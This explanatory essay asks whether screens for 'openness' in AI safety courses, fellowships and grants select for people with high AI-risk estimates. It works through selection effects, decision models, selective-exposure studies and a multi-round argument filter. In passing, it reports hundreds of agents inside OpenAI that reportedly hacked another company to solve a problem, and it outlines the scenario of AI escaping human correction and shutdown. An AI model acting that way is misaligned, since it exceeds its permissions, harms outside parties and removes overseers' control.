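# Why screening for openness to AI risk arguments can still select on risk conclusions

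## What does it mean for a screen to be neutral about AI risk?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing grave harm. Much of it concerns the worst case, in which AI systems kill everyone or leave people permanently unable to decide their own future. Newcomers mostly enter through a course, a fellowship, a grant or a job, and the organisations that offer these turn many applicants away. An organisation that wants independent minds might require no particular belief about the danger and ask only that applicants take the arguments for it seriously. But the people who take those arguments seriously may mostly be people who already find them fairly plausible. Screening for open-mindedness would then still admit a group that leans towards believing in the danger.

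### The arguments, and the numbers people put on them

The best-known argument concerns loss of control. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, may reach their goals in ways their makers would have forbidden. The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), gave the example of some 700 agents inside OpenAI that hacked into another company that summer to solve a problem. According to the argument, if agents become far more capable than people, take over much of the work of businesses and armies, and have goals that conflict with human ones, people may be unable to correct them or switch them off. David Krueger, who heads the non-profit Evitable, told the newspaper that people already delegate life-or-death decisions in war to AI.

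Others in the field think the AI apocalypse scenario has large gaps. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, disputed the scenario in which an AI system designs a lethal virus. He said that making one depends on sequence, temperature and the order of the steps, and that the attempt would more likely fail than succeed.

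A person's risk estimate is the probability they assign to advanced AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction or permanent disempowerment. No one can compute it from past frequencies, so it is a judgement, and people's judgements differ a great deal. In December 2024, AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked people who had published at six leading venues for their estimates. The mean was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from a median of 5% a year earlier, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about a tenth of the people it contacted replied.

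Individual estimates vary much more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists secondhand estimates of 20% for deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, 46% for alignment researcher Paul Christiano and 99.9% for computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while some researchers put the risk at effectively zero.

Part of the spread comes from people answering different questions. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a narrower event, a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of living people die within five years. The institute's report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, says the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. So one person can consistently give two estimates that differ by a factor of five, depending on how fast they assume AI will progress. Sorting people into "high" and "low", as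 the example further down does, is therefore a simplification. To compare applicants' estimates, an organisation would have to specify the event, the date and the assumed pace of progress.

### How people get in

A screen is any step that determines who enters the field, including application forms, interviews, reading requirements and a potential applicant's decision not to apply. An entrant is someone who has passed the screens and joined a course, fellowship, job or grant programme.

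The routes into AI safety work are connected. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field. MATS, which pairs fellows with research mentors, planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its Summer 2026 programme, with several stages of admission. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that over 35% of the fellows in its past cohorts went on to work there full-time on AI safety. Whoever selects fellows therefore also decides, to a fair degree, who gets later research jobs.

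The decision not to apply is the hardest screen to study because, unlike a rejection, it leaves organisers no record to count or review. *Applying to MATS*, a description of the programme for prospective applicants, expects some highly able readers to conclude that the programme does not suit them, and calls this "a feature and not a bug". The organisers of a Sydney AI Safety fellowship instead tell readers not to "self-select out". They have qualifications in mind, but people can also stay away because they think the subject is overblown.

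### Agreement, concern and openness

Organisations that want applicants who "get" AI risk can ask for different things. They might ask for agreement, meaning that the applicant thinks catastrophe is likely, or at least gives it more than some minimum probability. They might ask for stated concern, meaning that the applicant says they care about the risk and want to reduce it. Or they might ask for openness, meaning that the applicant is disposed to engage with arguments they don't yet accept and to change their mind if the arguments are good. Engagement here means putting time and effort into understanding and assessing an argument, whatever one concludes.

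In practice, people's estimates of AI risk don't determine how concerned they are, whether they want to work on it, or how open they are to the arguments. Someone who puts the risk at 2% may be deeply concerned, since 2% of everyone alive is over 160 million people. Someone who puts it at 40% may prefer to work on something else. Someone whose estimate is close to zero may be as open as anyone, having read the main arguments carefully and found a step she thinks fails.

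Published criteria rarely require agreement outright. In its undated advice to applicants, MATS asks for people "genuinely committed to alignment, security, and responsible governance", rather than people who want a general career in AI, and says they should "already be familiar with AI risk models". It explains that it is a philanthropically funded non-profit whose only goal is to reduce catastrophic AI risks. Applicants must therefore show both concern and past engagement. A skilled researcher who thinks the risk is one in a thousand could do so, but she would be unusual in committing herself to preventing something she does not expect to happen.

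BlueDot Impact comes closer to screening for openness. The undated post *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of task) sends anyone who has not "started thinking seriously about risks from advanced AI" to a two-hour introductory course first. That phrase doesn't require applicants to have reached any particular conclusion. But the post also says that BlueDot looks for people who are already taking action, such as applying for roles in the field or going to its events, and few people who have considered and dismissed the risks do that. *Am I the right fit for BlueDot's courses* leans further towards a conclusion: it describes the courses as tailored for those who "recognise the potential risks of emerging technologies", which assumes that those potential risks exist. *Avoid technical AI safety application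 mistakes*, by a reviewer of about 1,000 applications for BlueDot's technical course, lists three mistakes behind most rejections, including a failure to show enough commitment to making AI safer.

OpenAI announced a safety fellowship in 2026 and said that it would prioritise "research ability, technical judgment, and execution" over specific credentials. These criteria don't include any belief or motive. But the fellowship's entrants may still not have the same estimates of AI risk as equally skilled researchers who never applied, because a fellowship with "safety" in its name attracts some people more than others.

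### Neutrality is a matter of pass rates

A screen is neutral about AI risk if people of equal ability pass it at equal rates, whatever their risk estimate. This definition concerns outcomes, so neither the wording of the criteria nor the intentions of their writers settles whether a screen is neutral. A minimum height for police recruits, for example, can turn away more women than men without mentioning sex.

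Suppose 40 equally able people apply to a fellowship, 20 with high estimates of AI risk and 20 with low ones. The organisers don't ask for these estimates. They ask only what applicants have read on AI risk and what they made of it, and admit those whose answers show real engagement.

| | Applicants | Admitted | Pass rate | Share of applicants | Share of entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High estimate | 20 | 15 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
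| Low estimate | 20 | 5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |

A neutral screen that admitted the same number would have taken ten from each row. With this screen, 75% of entrants have high estimates, compared with 50% of applicants. The ratio of high to low estimates among entrants equals the ratio among applicants multiplied by the ratio of the two groups' pass rates, here 1 × (75% ÷ 25%) = 3. The overall admission rate doesn't affect this result if the ratio of pass rates stays the same. If the organisers admitted only three applicants with high estimates and one with a low estimate, 75% of entrants would still have high estimates.

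Other criteria could have the same effect without any reading test. The ARM Fund, which makes grants for work on AI risk, is most excited by applicants with a clear "theory of change", by which it means a concrete account of how their work will help make the arrival of powerful AI safe or otherwise reduce AI risk. This is a sensible thing for a funder to want, and the fund says it will sometimes support projects with a vaguer case. But people who think there is a lot of risk to reduce can more easily write such an account with conviction. Whether this tilts the fund's decisions is an empirical question that can't be settled from the wording of the criterion.

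Whether a screen is neutral under this definition depends largely on what "of equal ability" means. If knowing the standard arguments is part of being good at the job, a screen that rewards this knowledge may be neutral even though it passes more people with high risk estimates. If any capable recruit could learn the arguments in two weeks, the same screen favours people who were already interested. Which case applies probably depends on the job. A policy analyst who has to explain loss-of-control scenarios to officials needs the arguments on the first day, while an engineer who builds testing software may never need them.

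Checking whether a screen is neutral would require a record of applicants' views on AI risk. BlueDot Impact reviewed applicants it had rejected for a 2024 course, where most decisions rested on three open questions, and concluded in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that it probably should have accepted some of them. If it had also recorded every applicant's risk estimate beforehand and hidden it from reviewers, the review could have shown whether the people it missed were disproportionately skeptical of AI risk.

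A screen can be neutral about AI risk without producing entrants who mirror the whole population. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, while the public's figure was 35%. Suppose that people with technical skill tend to share the experts' view. A programme that selects only for technical skill will then admit people whose views resemble the experts', even though it treats equally skilled applicants alike. To make its entrants mirror the public, it would have to favour people with lower estimates, which a neutral screen does not do.

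A form can be neutral among the people who fill it in and still pass on a skew that arose earlier. Suppose 32 of 40 applicants have high estimates of AI risk because most doubters never applied. A form that admits half of each group then yields 16 people with high estimates and 4 with low ones. The route into the field as a whole is not neutral, even though the form is, because the decision whether to apply is also a screen.

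### Selection and treatment

Suppose each person in the example with a high estimate puts the risk at 30%, and each person with a low estimate puts it at 2%. The applicants' average is then 16% and the entrants' is 23%. Nobody has changed their mind, so the seven-point gap is a selection effect, a difference between a group and the wider population that comes from who joined the group. If the entrants then take the course and their average rises to 26%, the extra three points are a treatment effect, a difference that comes from what happened to people after they joined, such as what they read and were taught. An observer who compared graduates with the original applicants would see a ten-point gap and might attribute all of it to the teaching.

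Separating selection effects from treatment effects requires asking people before they start. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) did this for an event at Harvard. The median answer before the event fell in the band from 40% to 60%, compared with a median of 5% among the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The speakers can't have caused this gap, because it existed before they spoke. The paper attributes it partly to self-selection, and partly to changes in the wording and answer format and to the more than two years between the surveys. But some of the audience may have come with high estimates because of an earlier course or book, in which case the event's selection effect would include the treatment effect of that course or book.

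With these terms the argument under examination can be set out in four steps.

1. Organisers can't observe openness directly. What they can observe is mostly engagement: what applicants have read, written or done about AI risk, and how willing they seem to do more.
2. Among equally able people, those with a higher prior estimate (the risk estimate a person holds before engaging with the arguments in question) engage more readily.
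3. A screen for openness therefore passes people with high estimates more often than equally able people with low ones. It is not neutral, and entrants' estimates run above those of the people it was choosing from before any teaching starts.
4. Anyone who treats entrants' agreement as evidence that the risk is high, without allowing for the screen, gives that agreement too much weight.

The third step follows from the first two, so a critic has to dispute one of those. The critic could challenge the first by producing a test that a well-read sceptic passes as easily as a well-read believer. The second is a claim about psychology. It has an obvious rationale, since a person who thinks an argument is almost certainly wrong expects to gain little from spending ten hours on it. But some people are most eager to read what they hope to refute, and only evidence can show how many. The fourth step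 concerns what other people may infer from the entrants' views. One could accept the first three steps and still think the entrants' estimates are correct.

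## Why do people who find the arguments worth hearing already lean towards them?

The second step of that argument claims that people with higher prior estimates engage more readily, and this could be true even if they aren't biased. Learning the arguments about AI risk takes time, and someone deciding whether to spend it can ask whether good arguments would change what she does. Many people with very low estimates would do nothing differently, because even a good argument would leave the danger too improbable for them to act on.

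### Engagement as a decision

Lin and Tung (2025), in *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update*, formally model this kind of choice, using vaccines as the example. A person has an estimate of how well a vaccine works and will take it only if that estimate passes a threshold, such as the effectiveness of the vaccine she would otherwise get. Before deciding, she can read a report at some cost. The report helps her only if it might move her estimate across the threshold and so change her decision. Lin and Tung prove that the net value of reading falls as her estimate gets further from the threshold, as she holds it more firmly relative to the accuracy of the report, and as the cost rises. So for anyone below the threshold, reading is worth more the higher her prior estimate.

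The same reasoning applies to AI risk. Suppose Ana could spend 200 hours on work that reduces the risk. She would value that work at 1,000 hours of her time if advanced AI is heading for catastrophe and at nothing if it isn't, so she will do it only if she thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 20%. She can read the main arguments first. There is a 50% chance that she will find the case strong if the danger is real, and a 10% chance if it isn't.

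| Ana's prior estimate | Her estimate if the case proves strong | Her estimate if it proves weak | Value of reading, in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | 0.6% | 0 |
| 10% | 35.7% | 5.8% | 22 |
| 20% | 55.6% | 12.2% | 64 |
| 40% | 76.9% | 27.0% | 0 |

With a prior estimate of 10%, Ana has a 14% chance of finding the case strong, which would raise her estimate to 35.7%. The work would then be worth 357 hours to her and would take 200, a gain of 157. Her expected gain from reading the arguments is 14% of that, or 22 hours, so she should read them if it takes less time than that. With a prior estimate of 1%, even a strong case leaves her far below the 20% at which the work becomes worthwhile, so reading is worth nothing to her.

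The last row is a problem for the claim that engagement rises with the prior estimate. At 40%, Ana will do the work whatever she reads, so reading can't help her decide whether to do it. But the arguments can still help her choose what work to do, because they concern which dangers are most likely and what might prevent them. If reading also made her 200 hours a tenth more useful, it would be worth 40 hours to her at an estimate of 40%, 74 hours at 20%, 27 hours at 10% and still nothing at 1%. So the value of engaging doesn't rise steadily with the estimate, but peaks near the point where a person would change what she does. The argument about screens requires only that people well below their threshold gain little.

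Lin and Tung's result about firmness implies that the doubters who engage will mostly be people who aren't firm in their doubts. Two people might both put the risk at 1%, though one has barely thought about it and the other has worked on machine learning for years and knows the usual arguments. The first might learn something on a course that shifts her estimate a long way. The second doesn't expect to, so she has less reason to enrol. A discussion group with several doubters may therefore still not hear the best objections.

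Differences in estimates don't require differences in values or intelligence either. Emrik, in *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives three conditions under which the experts in a field will lean towards its premises even if all of them are perfectly rational and share the same priors and values:

1. Through luck, people have come across different pieces of evidence.
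2. They choose a field by something like the value of the information they expect to gain there.
3. That value is higher the more a person accepts the field's premises.

Emrik's examples are string theorists, philosophers of religion and the people who have spent longest thinking about powerful AI. Emrik assumes that everyone shares the same "priors", meaning their starting points before they have seen any evidence. By the time someone first hears of a course on AI risk, she has already come across some evidence by chance, and her estimate at that point reflects it.

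A commenter on the post objected that Aumann's agreement theorem rules this out, since rational people with the same priors and common knowledge of each other's estimates can't disagree. Emrik replied that the objection assumes people communicate every belief to everyone faster than they form new ones. The reply seems right about real fields. People who think a field rests on a mistake rarely talk at length with the people inside it, so the two groups don't pool what they know.

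### A thousand people

People differ in how much free time they have and what they have at stake, so a higher risk estimate makes them more likely to engage but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose 1,000 people hear about an introductory course on AI risk. Beforehand, 600 estimate the risk at 1%, 300 at 10% and 100 at 40%, for a mean of 7.6%. Suppose also that 10% of the first group engage, 40% of the second and 80% of the third.

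| Prior estimate | People | Share who engage | Engagers | Estimate after reading evidence that multiplies the odds by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 10% | 60 | 4.8% |
| 10% | 300 | 40% | 120 | 35.7% |
| 40% | 100 | 80% | 80 | 76.9% |

The 260 engagers have a mean prior estimate of 17.2%, more than twice the mean of the thousand people they came from. This difference exists before anyone has read anything or an organiser has turned anyone away. The group with the lowest estimates makes up 60% of the thousand but only 23% of the engagers.

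In general, the average estimate among people who engage exceeds the population average by the covariance of estimates and engagement rates, divided by the average engagement rate. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is 0.0248 and the average engagement rate is 0.26, which gives a gap of 9.6 percentage points. If engagement rates didn't vary with people's estimates, the covariance and the gap would both be zero.

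### Why reading the arguments doesn't close the gap

The skew at the start still matters even if the engagers go on to read the evidence and revise their estimates to fit it, and odds make it easier to see why. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so an estimate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and an estimate of 40% is odds of 2 to 3. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, a person multiplies her old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. In Ana's case, finding the arguments strong had a likelihood ratio of 50% ÷ 10% = 5.

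If everyone who engages reads the same material and it multiplies each person's odds by 5, the engagers' mean estimate rises from 17.2% to 41.3%. If all 1,000 people read it and responded in the same way, their mean would rise from 7.6% to 21.3%. The gap between the engagers and the full group would then grow from 9.6 points before reading to 20 points after.

Taking the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, turns the multiplication into addition. An estimate of 1% has log-odds of −4.60, and an estimate of 40% has log-odds of −0.41. Multiplying the odds by 5 adds 1.61 to each, so both people have learned the same amount and are still 4.19 apart after reading. The gap in percentage points grows because adding 1.61 moves one person from 40% to 77% but the other only from 1% to 5%.

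If the material counted against the risk and divided everyone's odds by 5, the engagers would end at 4.7% and the full thousand at 1.9%. The gap in points would shrink, but the engagers' estimate would still be more than twice as high. Only overwhelming evidence would bring the estimates close together. If the material multiplied the odds by 1,000, the engagers would reach 97.5% and the full group 94.3%. Evidence on AI risk is nowhere near that strong, since researchers who have studied it for years still have very different estimates.

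Comparing the engagers with the people who stayed away makes the gap look wider still. In the example, the 740 who stayed away have a mean estimate of 4.2%, which is 37 points below the engagers' mean. The same reading would have raised their mean to only 14.3%, leaving a gap of 27 points.

If an outsider knew the engagers' estimates from before and after they read the material, she could see how much it had changed them. If it had multiplied their odds by 5, she could apply the same factor to her own odds, which would move an estimate of 1% to 4.8%. If she knew only that informed people put the risk at 41%, she might move much further than the evidence warrants.

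This assumes a shared likelihood ratio, meaning that the same material has the same force for every reader. One reason to doubt that is that the force of an argument depends on what else a person believes. An argument about AI agents escaping human control, for example, will count for less with someone who expects AI progress to stall. People may also judge arguments as stronger when they already agree with the conclusion, a tendency called myside bias.

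In late 2021, Lin and Tung recruited 1,066 people in Taiwan through Facebook advertisements and asked how effective they thought each of five COVID-19 vaccines was. Participants ranked the vaccines by how much they wanted to read about each one and chose up to three reports. Lin and Tung then randomly gave people either the reports they wanted or reports on other vaccines, to see how they responded to information they would normally have skipped. Participants tended to choose reports on vaccines they already knew about and thought effective. They also changed their estimates more after reading reports they had chosen than after reading other reports that disagreed equally with their earlier estimates.

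This need not be bias. In the model, people choose to read reports they expect to be accurate, and it is reasonable for them to change their beliefs more in response to accurate information. But the extra change in belief appeared only when the report was better news about the vaccine than the person had expected, which Lin and Tung treat as suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning. The vaccine study also differs from the AI risk case because participants read trial statistics, not arguments about a future event.

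If something similar happens with AI risk, the example understates the gap. Suppose the people who stayed away would have only doubled their odds after the same reading. The full thousand would then have reached 16.2% instead of 21.3%, and the engagers' 41.3% would overestimate everyone's view after reading by 25 points.

The available material may also favor one side. Emrik notes that the people who spend the most time on a subject tend to be those who take it seriously, so supporters produce the most arguments and the most polished ones. Emrik doesn't believe in homeopathy but expects that a homeopath would sound more technically literate in a public debate on it. Similarly, a doubter who reads about AI risk may find careful arguments on one side and brief dismissals on the other, even if the dismissals are correct.

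### Is it closed-minded to refuse?

Many doubters probably stay away because they have decided that the arguments aren't worth their time, which people in the field may mistake for closed-mindedness. Nobody can examine every claim that would matter if it were true. Most people, for example, have never studied the case for homeopathy. Someone who puts AI risk at 1% and spends her evenings reading about pandemics instead may be just as ready to change her mind in response to a good argument as someone who enrols on the course, but she doesn't expect to hear one.

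A stranger reason for refusing to hear a case is that its conclusion seems false, so being persuaded would make one's beliefs worse. In *Risking Belief*, the philosopher John Schwenkler (2020) asks when this could be a good reason to refuse. He considers and rejects several general policies. Someone who always treats her present beliefs as fixed will miss chances to learn. Someone who always listens, confident that the truth will win out, overestimates how well people resist bad arguments that look good. Listening cautiously is better, but people's caution can lapse, and it often consists of relying on the very beliefs in dispute. For example, a religious fundamentalist who attends a scientific lecture but rejects every finding that conflicts with her faith is no more open-minded for having attended.

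Having reasons for one's belief isn't enough either, since a conspiracy theorist can usually produce plenty. Schwenkler's own answer is that a person can reasonably refuse to engage with a view because it is false only if she knows that it is false. He compares someone who goes home because the stove is on with someone who goes home because she mistakenly thinks it is on. The fact that the stove is on can justify only the first person's trip. Likewise, a scholar who knows that an extremist ideology is wrong can count the risk of being drawn into it as a reason to keep away, but someone who merely believes that mainstream news is propaganda can't justify avoiding it in the same way.

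One objection is that believers usually think they know. Schwenkler accepts this and says he is explaining how refusing to listen could ever be rational, not offering a test of whether someone really knows. His account is therefore a limited guide to action, but it has a fairly clear implication for AI risk. Someone who gives the risk a probability of 1% is admitting that she doesn't know it is zero, so she can't refuse to hear the arguments simply because she expects them to be wrong. Schwenkler also holds that people have reason to engage with philosophical argument because, unlike the methods of a manipulative cult, it is a way of learning. But listening takes time, and a better use of that time can easily outweigh a small reason to listen.

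Schwenkler's distinction between argument and manipulation leaves doubters some room to be wary of a particular course. Several weeks among enthusiastic peers, with jobs and grants in prospect, involve social pressure as well as argument. A doubter might therefore decline the course and read the syllabus at home. But her suspicion would need grounds that don't depend on her view of AI risk. Schwenkler warns against reasoning like that of an atheist who dismisses religious experience as hallucination because he already takes atheism for granted.

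A friend's change of mind can be enough to make a case worth hearing. In *Religious conversion, transformative experience, and disagreement*, Helen De Cruz imagines two atheist philosophers, Miguel and Catherine, friends since graduate school who know the same arguments about God. Miguel learns at a conference that Catherine has become a theist, but she leaves for the airport before she can explain. De Cruz argues that he should at least write to ask for her reasons, because someone he respects, with much the same background, may have found something he missed. In the decision model, Catherine's conversion raises the expected value of hearing her reasons, and sending an email takes almost no effort.

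But De Cruz also observes that when a friend joins a group whose beliefs strike people as outlandish, they start to doubt the friend rather than reconsider the beliefs. Their reaction depends on whether the view was already a "live option" for them, a phrase she takes from William James. When a friend leaves a good job to work on AI safety, one person might therefore read about it, while another might conclude that the friend has lost his judgement. The first person probably gave the arguments some credence already.

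### What people choose to read

The model describes people who weigh pros and cons. Psychologists have tested a simpler idea, called selective exposure, which is that people prefer information that agrees with them. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants in total. In a typical study, people state an opinion or make a decision, such as whether to extend a manager's contract, and then choose articles from a list in which half support their position and half don't.

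On average, people preferred information that agreed with their views by 0.36 standard deviations, which Hart and colleagues call a moderate effect. This corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.92, or roughly two choices of agreeing information for each choice of opposing information. Dolores Albarracín, a co-author, described the result more hopefully in a University of Illinois news release, saying that people will seek out the other side close to one time in three.

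The preference was stronger on questions connected to people's values (0.51, against 0.24 for other questions) and when the starting point was a belief (0.53) rather than past behaviour (0.29). It was much stronger among people who scored high on closed-mindedness (0.69) than among those who scored low (0.11), although these two figures come from only six samples each. If organisers could observe open-mindedness as a trait, they might find people whose reading depends little on what they already think.

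In their meta-analysis, Hart and colleagues found a weaker preference for agreeable information among confident people (0.23) than among unconfident ones (0.45), presumably because challenges don't threaten confident people. But in the decision model, firmly held beliefs make reading less worthwhile. A confident doubter might therefore be comfortable reading the case for AI risk and still not bother to.

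These studies also didn't test whether people choose to take up a subject at all. Hart and colleagues included only studies that offered people both sides, because someone who ignores criticism of a politician may simply ignore all news. Most participants were students in laboratories, and half of the samples date from 1981 or earlier. The HIV-prevention programmes that Hart and colleagues discuss are closer to a course on AI risk. An earlier meta-analysis they cite found that about a quarter of eligible people turned the programmes down, and that people who rarely used condoms were more likely to refuse. They suggest that these people expected the programme to challenge their behaviour. It is equally possible that some thought their own risk was low and the programme a waste of time.

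The laboratory figure can be used to check the 1,000-person example, whose engagement rates were assumptions. Suppose that 25% of people with an estimate of 1% engage, 32% of those at 10% and 39% of those at 40%, so that the odds of engaging are 1.92 times as high in the last group as in the first. The engagers' mean prior estimate is then 9.4%, compared with 7.6% for everyone, so a preference of this size would produce only a mild skew. But picking an article from a list takes moments and taking a course takes weeks, and people with little to gain have more reason to drop out when more time is required. The engagers' true mean could be well above 9.4%, and neither body of research shows how far.

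Some researchers doubt that people choose agreeable information much. According to *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation* (2023), Freedman and Sears attributed most exposure to agreeable information to circumstances such as education, occupation and social connections, which happen to surround people with views like their own. *Conservative bias, selective political exposure and truly false consensus beliefs* (2021), a German study of opinions on refugees, found evidence against this explanation. Political ideology predicted who had agreeable sources of information, but none of the news media in the study did.

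Circumstances probably have a good deal of influence on who hears the arguments about AI risk. A programmer in San Francisco may hear them over lunch without having decided to look into them, while an equally able nurse in Leeds may never meet anyone who makes them. If engagement depends mostly on circumstances like these, the engagers' high risk estimates may be largely a treatment effect of hearing the arguments, rather than a sign that believers seek them out.

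Later experiments have mostly supported selective exposure but complicated the explanation for it. Lin and Tung cite Faia and colleagues, who found in two experiments on COVID-19 information that people preferred information that fit their ideology and changed their beliefs more after reading it. They also cite Chopra and colleagues, who found that fact-checking reduced people's demand for news from their own side and increased their demand for news from the other side. More accurate news should be more useful, so people evidently want something besides accuracy from news that agrees with them.

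Fear can weaken the link between engaging with the arguments and already leaning towards them. In *When freedom of choice leads to bias* (2022), people who faced a suggested threat to their health tended to choose reassuring information, perhaps even when it conflicted with their own opinion, though the study's conclusions are tentative. Human extinction is a frightening subject, so some people who find the AI risk arguments fairly plausible may avoid them. That would leave fewer people with high risk estimates among those who engage.

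### When other motives dominate

People also read arguments out of curiosity, even when they don't expect them to be right. Another commenter on Emrik's post objected to the string theory example, arguing that the mathematics is meaningful whether or not it describes our universe, so a person needn't believe the theory to find it worth studying. Emrik answered that physicists who believe in the theory, or at least think its mathematics reveals something, are still more likely to choose it. Both points could apply to AI risk, which raises questions about minds, goals and evolution that appeal to people who doubt the conclusion. However, curiosity may be related to belief. In Lin and Tung's experiment, people mostly wanted to read about the vaccines they already knew, even when the analysis accounted for which ones they had received.

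Some people enjoy arguing and will take up almost any position to test it. Pay can also make the arguments worth hearing by compensating people for their time. If Ana's reading takes 25 hours and she values a stipend more than those hours, the reading is worthwhile for her even at an estimate of 1%. Lin and Tung recommend something similar for new vaccines. They argue that publishing more data won't reach people who have already filtered it out, so governments may have to offer an incentive for a first look.

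The wish to refute the arguments could reverse the skew. Hart and colleagues found that people's preference for agreeable information became a preference for disagreeable information (−0.39) in the 11 samples where the latter was more useful for their task, such as preparing for a debate. A critic who plans to write against AI risk has a strong reason to read the arguments closely, but she may not choose the best ones. In a 1969 experiment by Lowin, which Hart and colleagues include, people preferred opposing arguments to supporting ones when both came from poor sources, which made the opposing ones easy to refute. When the sources were good, people preferred supporting arguments. Critics who read mainly the weakest versions will barely change their estimates.

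Each motive changes the engagement rates, and the effect on the 1,000 people follows from the arithmetic.

| What drives engagement | Share who engage at 1%, 10% and 40% | Engagers' mean before reading | After reading (odds × 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, as in the main example | 10%, 40%, 80% | 17.2% | 41.3% |
| A preference of the size found in laboratories | 25%, 32%, 39% | 9.4% | 25.1% |
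| Curiosity, pleasure or pay, unrelated to the estimate | 26%, 26%, 26% | 7.6% | 21.3% |
| The wish to refute | 30%, 20%, 20% | 6.1% | 17.5% |

If people engage with the arguments mainly out of curiosity, for the pleasure of arguing or for pay, the engagers are a fair sample of the thousand, and their estimates after reading match what the whole group's would have been. If they engage mainly to refute the arguments, their estimates are too low. One way to check this mechanism is to compare two courses on the same material. A course that people take for pay or as a degree requirement should attract people with lower prior estimates than one they take in their spare time.

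The table covers only reading of the arguments. Even if doubters and believers read them at equal rates, entrants could still lean towards believing them, because critics who read in order to refute may write a review and never apply for anything.

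## What happens when the arguments come in several rounds?

The thousand people in the earlier example chose once whether to read the arguments, and *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* likewise treats entering a field as a single choice. In practice, someone who looks into AI risk chooses at each step whether to continue. She reads an article, and if she finds it persuasive enough, she reads a longer one, raises an objection and looks up the reply.

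The economist Philip Trammell argued in a blog post that repeated rounds of argument can leave a claim surrounded by well-informed believers even if most people would reject it after hearing the whole case. His examples are the claims that AI safety research is the most valuable use of philanthropic money and talent, and that Sikhism is true. Noosphere89 (2025) reposted the central passage on LessWrong under Trammell's title, *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, which is the question believers tend to ask when they hear that someone disagrees.

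### How the filter works

Trammell describes a process that repeats:

1. Someone comes across an uncommon claim and hears a first round of arguments for it.
2. How compelling the round seems to her equals its true strength plus a random error, which averages zero across people.
3. If the round doesn't seem compelling enough, she stops. If it does, she decides that the claim deserves more of her time.
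4. She explains why she still has doubts, and whoever is making the case replies with another round.

Because of the random error, some people who hear an argument will continue and others will stop by chance. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the true strength of a round is half a standard deviation above the level at which people continue. About 69% of hearers will continue and 31% will stop. Those who stop may have read a muddled explanation or been tired that evening.

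After a few rounds, most of the people who have engaged beyond a certain depth may believe the claim. Trammell's explanation is that only people who happened to be persuaded by the early arguments hear the later ones. If someone picked people at random and made them hear every argument, he argues, most would not be persuaded.

Suppose the case for a claim has five rounds of argument, 1,000 people hear the first round, and 70% of the people who hear each round accept it.

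| Round | People who hear it | People who accept it | People who leave | Share of hearers who go on to accept the whole case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 17% |
| 2 | 700 | 490 | 210 | 24% |
| 3 | 490 | 343 | 147 | 34% |
| 4 | 343 | 240 | 103 | 49% |
| 5 | 240 | 168 | 72 | 70% |

Only 24% of the 1,000 people hear round five, and 70% of those accept it. A believer who asked everyone familiar with the full case would find that 70% agreed with her. But if all 1,000 people had to hear all five rounds, only 17% would accept every one.

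The pattern depends on each round being fairly persuasive. If only 40% of hearers accepted each round, about 26 people would hear round five and 10 would accept it, so believers would be a minority even among the best informed. Believers can form a majority only if the late rounds persuade more than half of their hearers, or if the hearers leaned towards the claim from the start.

People with higher prior estimates are probably easier to persuade. Suppose that, of a thousand people, half accept the argument in any round with a probability of 90% and the other half with a probability of 50%, and that only those who accept it hear the next round. Round one persuades 70% of its hearers. Because the harder-to-persuade people leave faster, the acceptance rate then climbs to 76%, 81%, 84% and 87% in rounds two to five. By round five, 91% of the hearers come from the easily persuaded half. Someone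 watching might conclude that the later arguments are better, although in this example all five are equally good.

### Why each sceptic looks mistaken

Trammell finds another consequence more disturbing. When a case has many steps that each seem plausible, sceptics reject different steps, and most people disagree with each sceptic about the step she rejects.

One can split the argument about loss of control into five such steps: AI systems become more capable than people, take over much of their work, have goals that conflict with human goals, avoid correction and keep control permanently.

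In the example with 70% acceptance, 300 people leave because they doubt that AI will become so capable. Another 103 accept the first three steps but leave because they expect that people would manage to correct the systems. The 240 people who reach round five have all accepted the first four steps, so they all think the 760 who left were wrong about the step at which they left.

The sceptics don't support one another's objections either. Someone who left at round four accepted the first three steps, so she thinks the 657 people who left before her did so for a bad reason. If a pollster had all 1,000 people hear every step and asked about each one separately, 70% would accept each step. Each sceptic would be in a minority on the step she rejected, even though 83% would reject the case as a whole.

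This can happen even when people reason well about each step. Someone who gives each of five steps an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, can reasonably call each one likely. But the chance that all five are true is only 33%. Someone who accepts each step as good enough to continue, and then treats it as settled, will end up much more confident than that.

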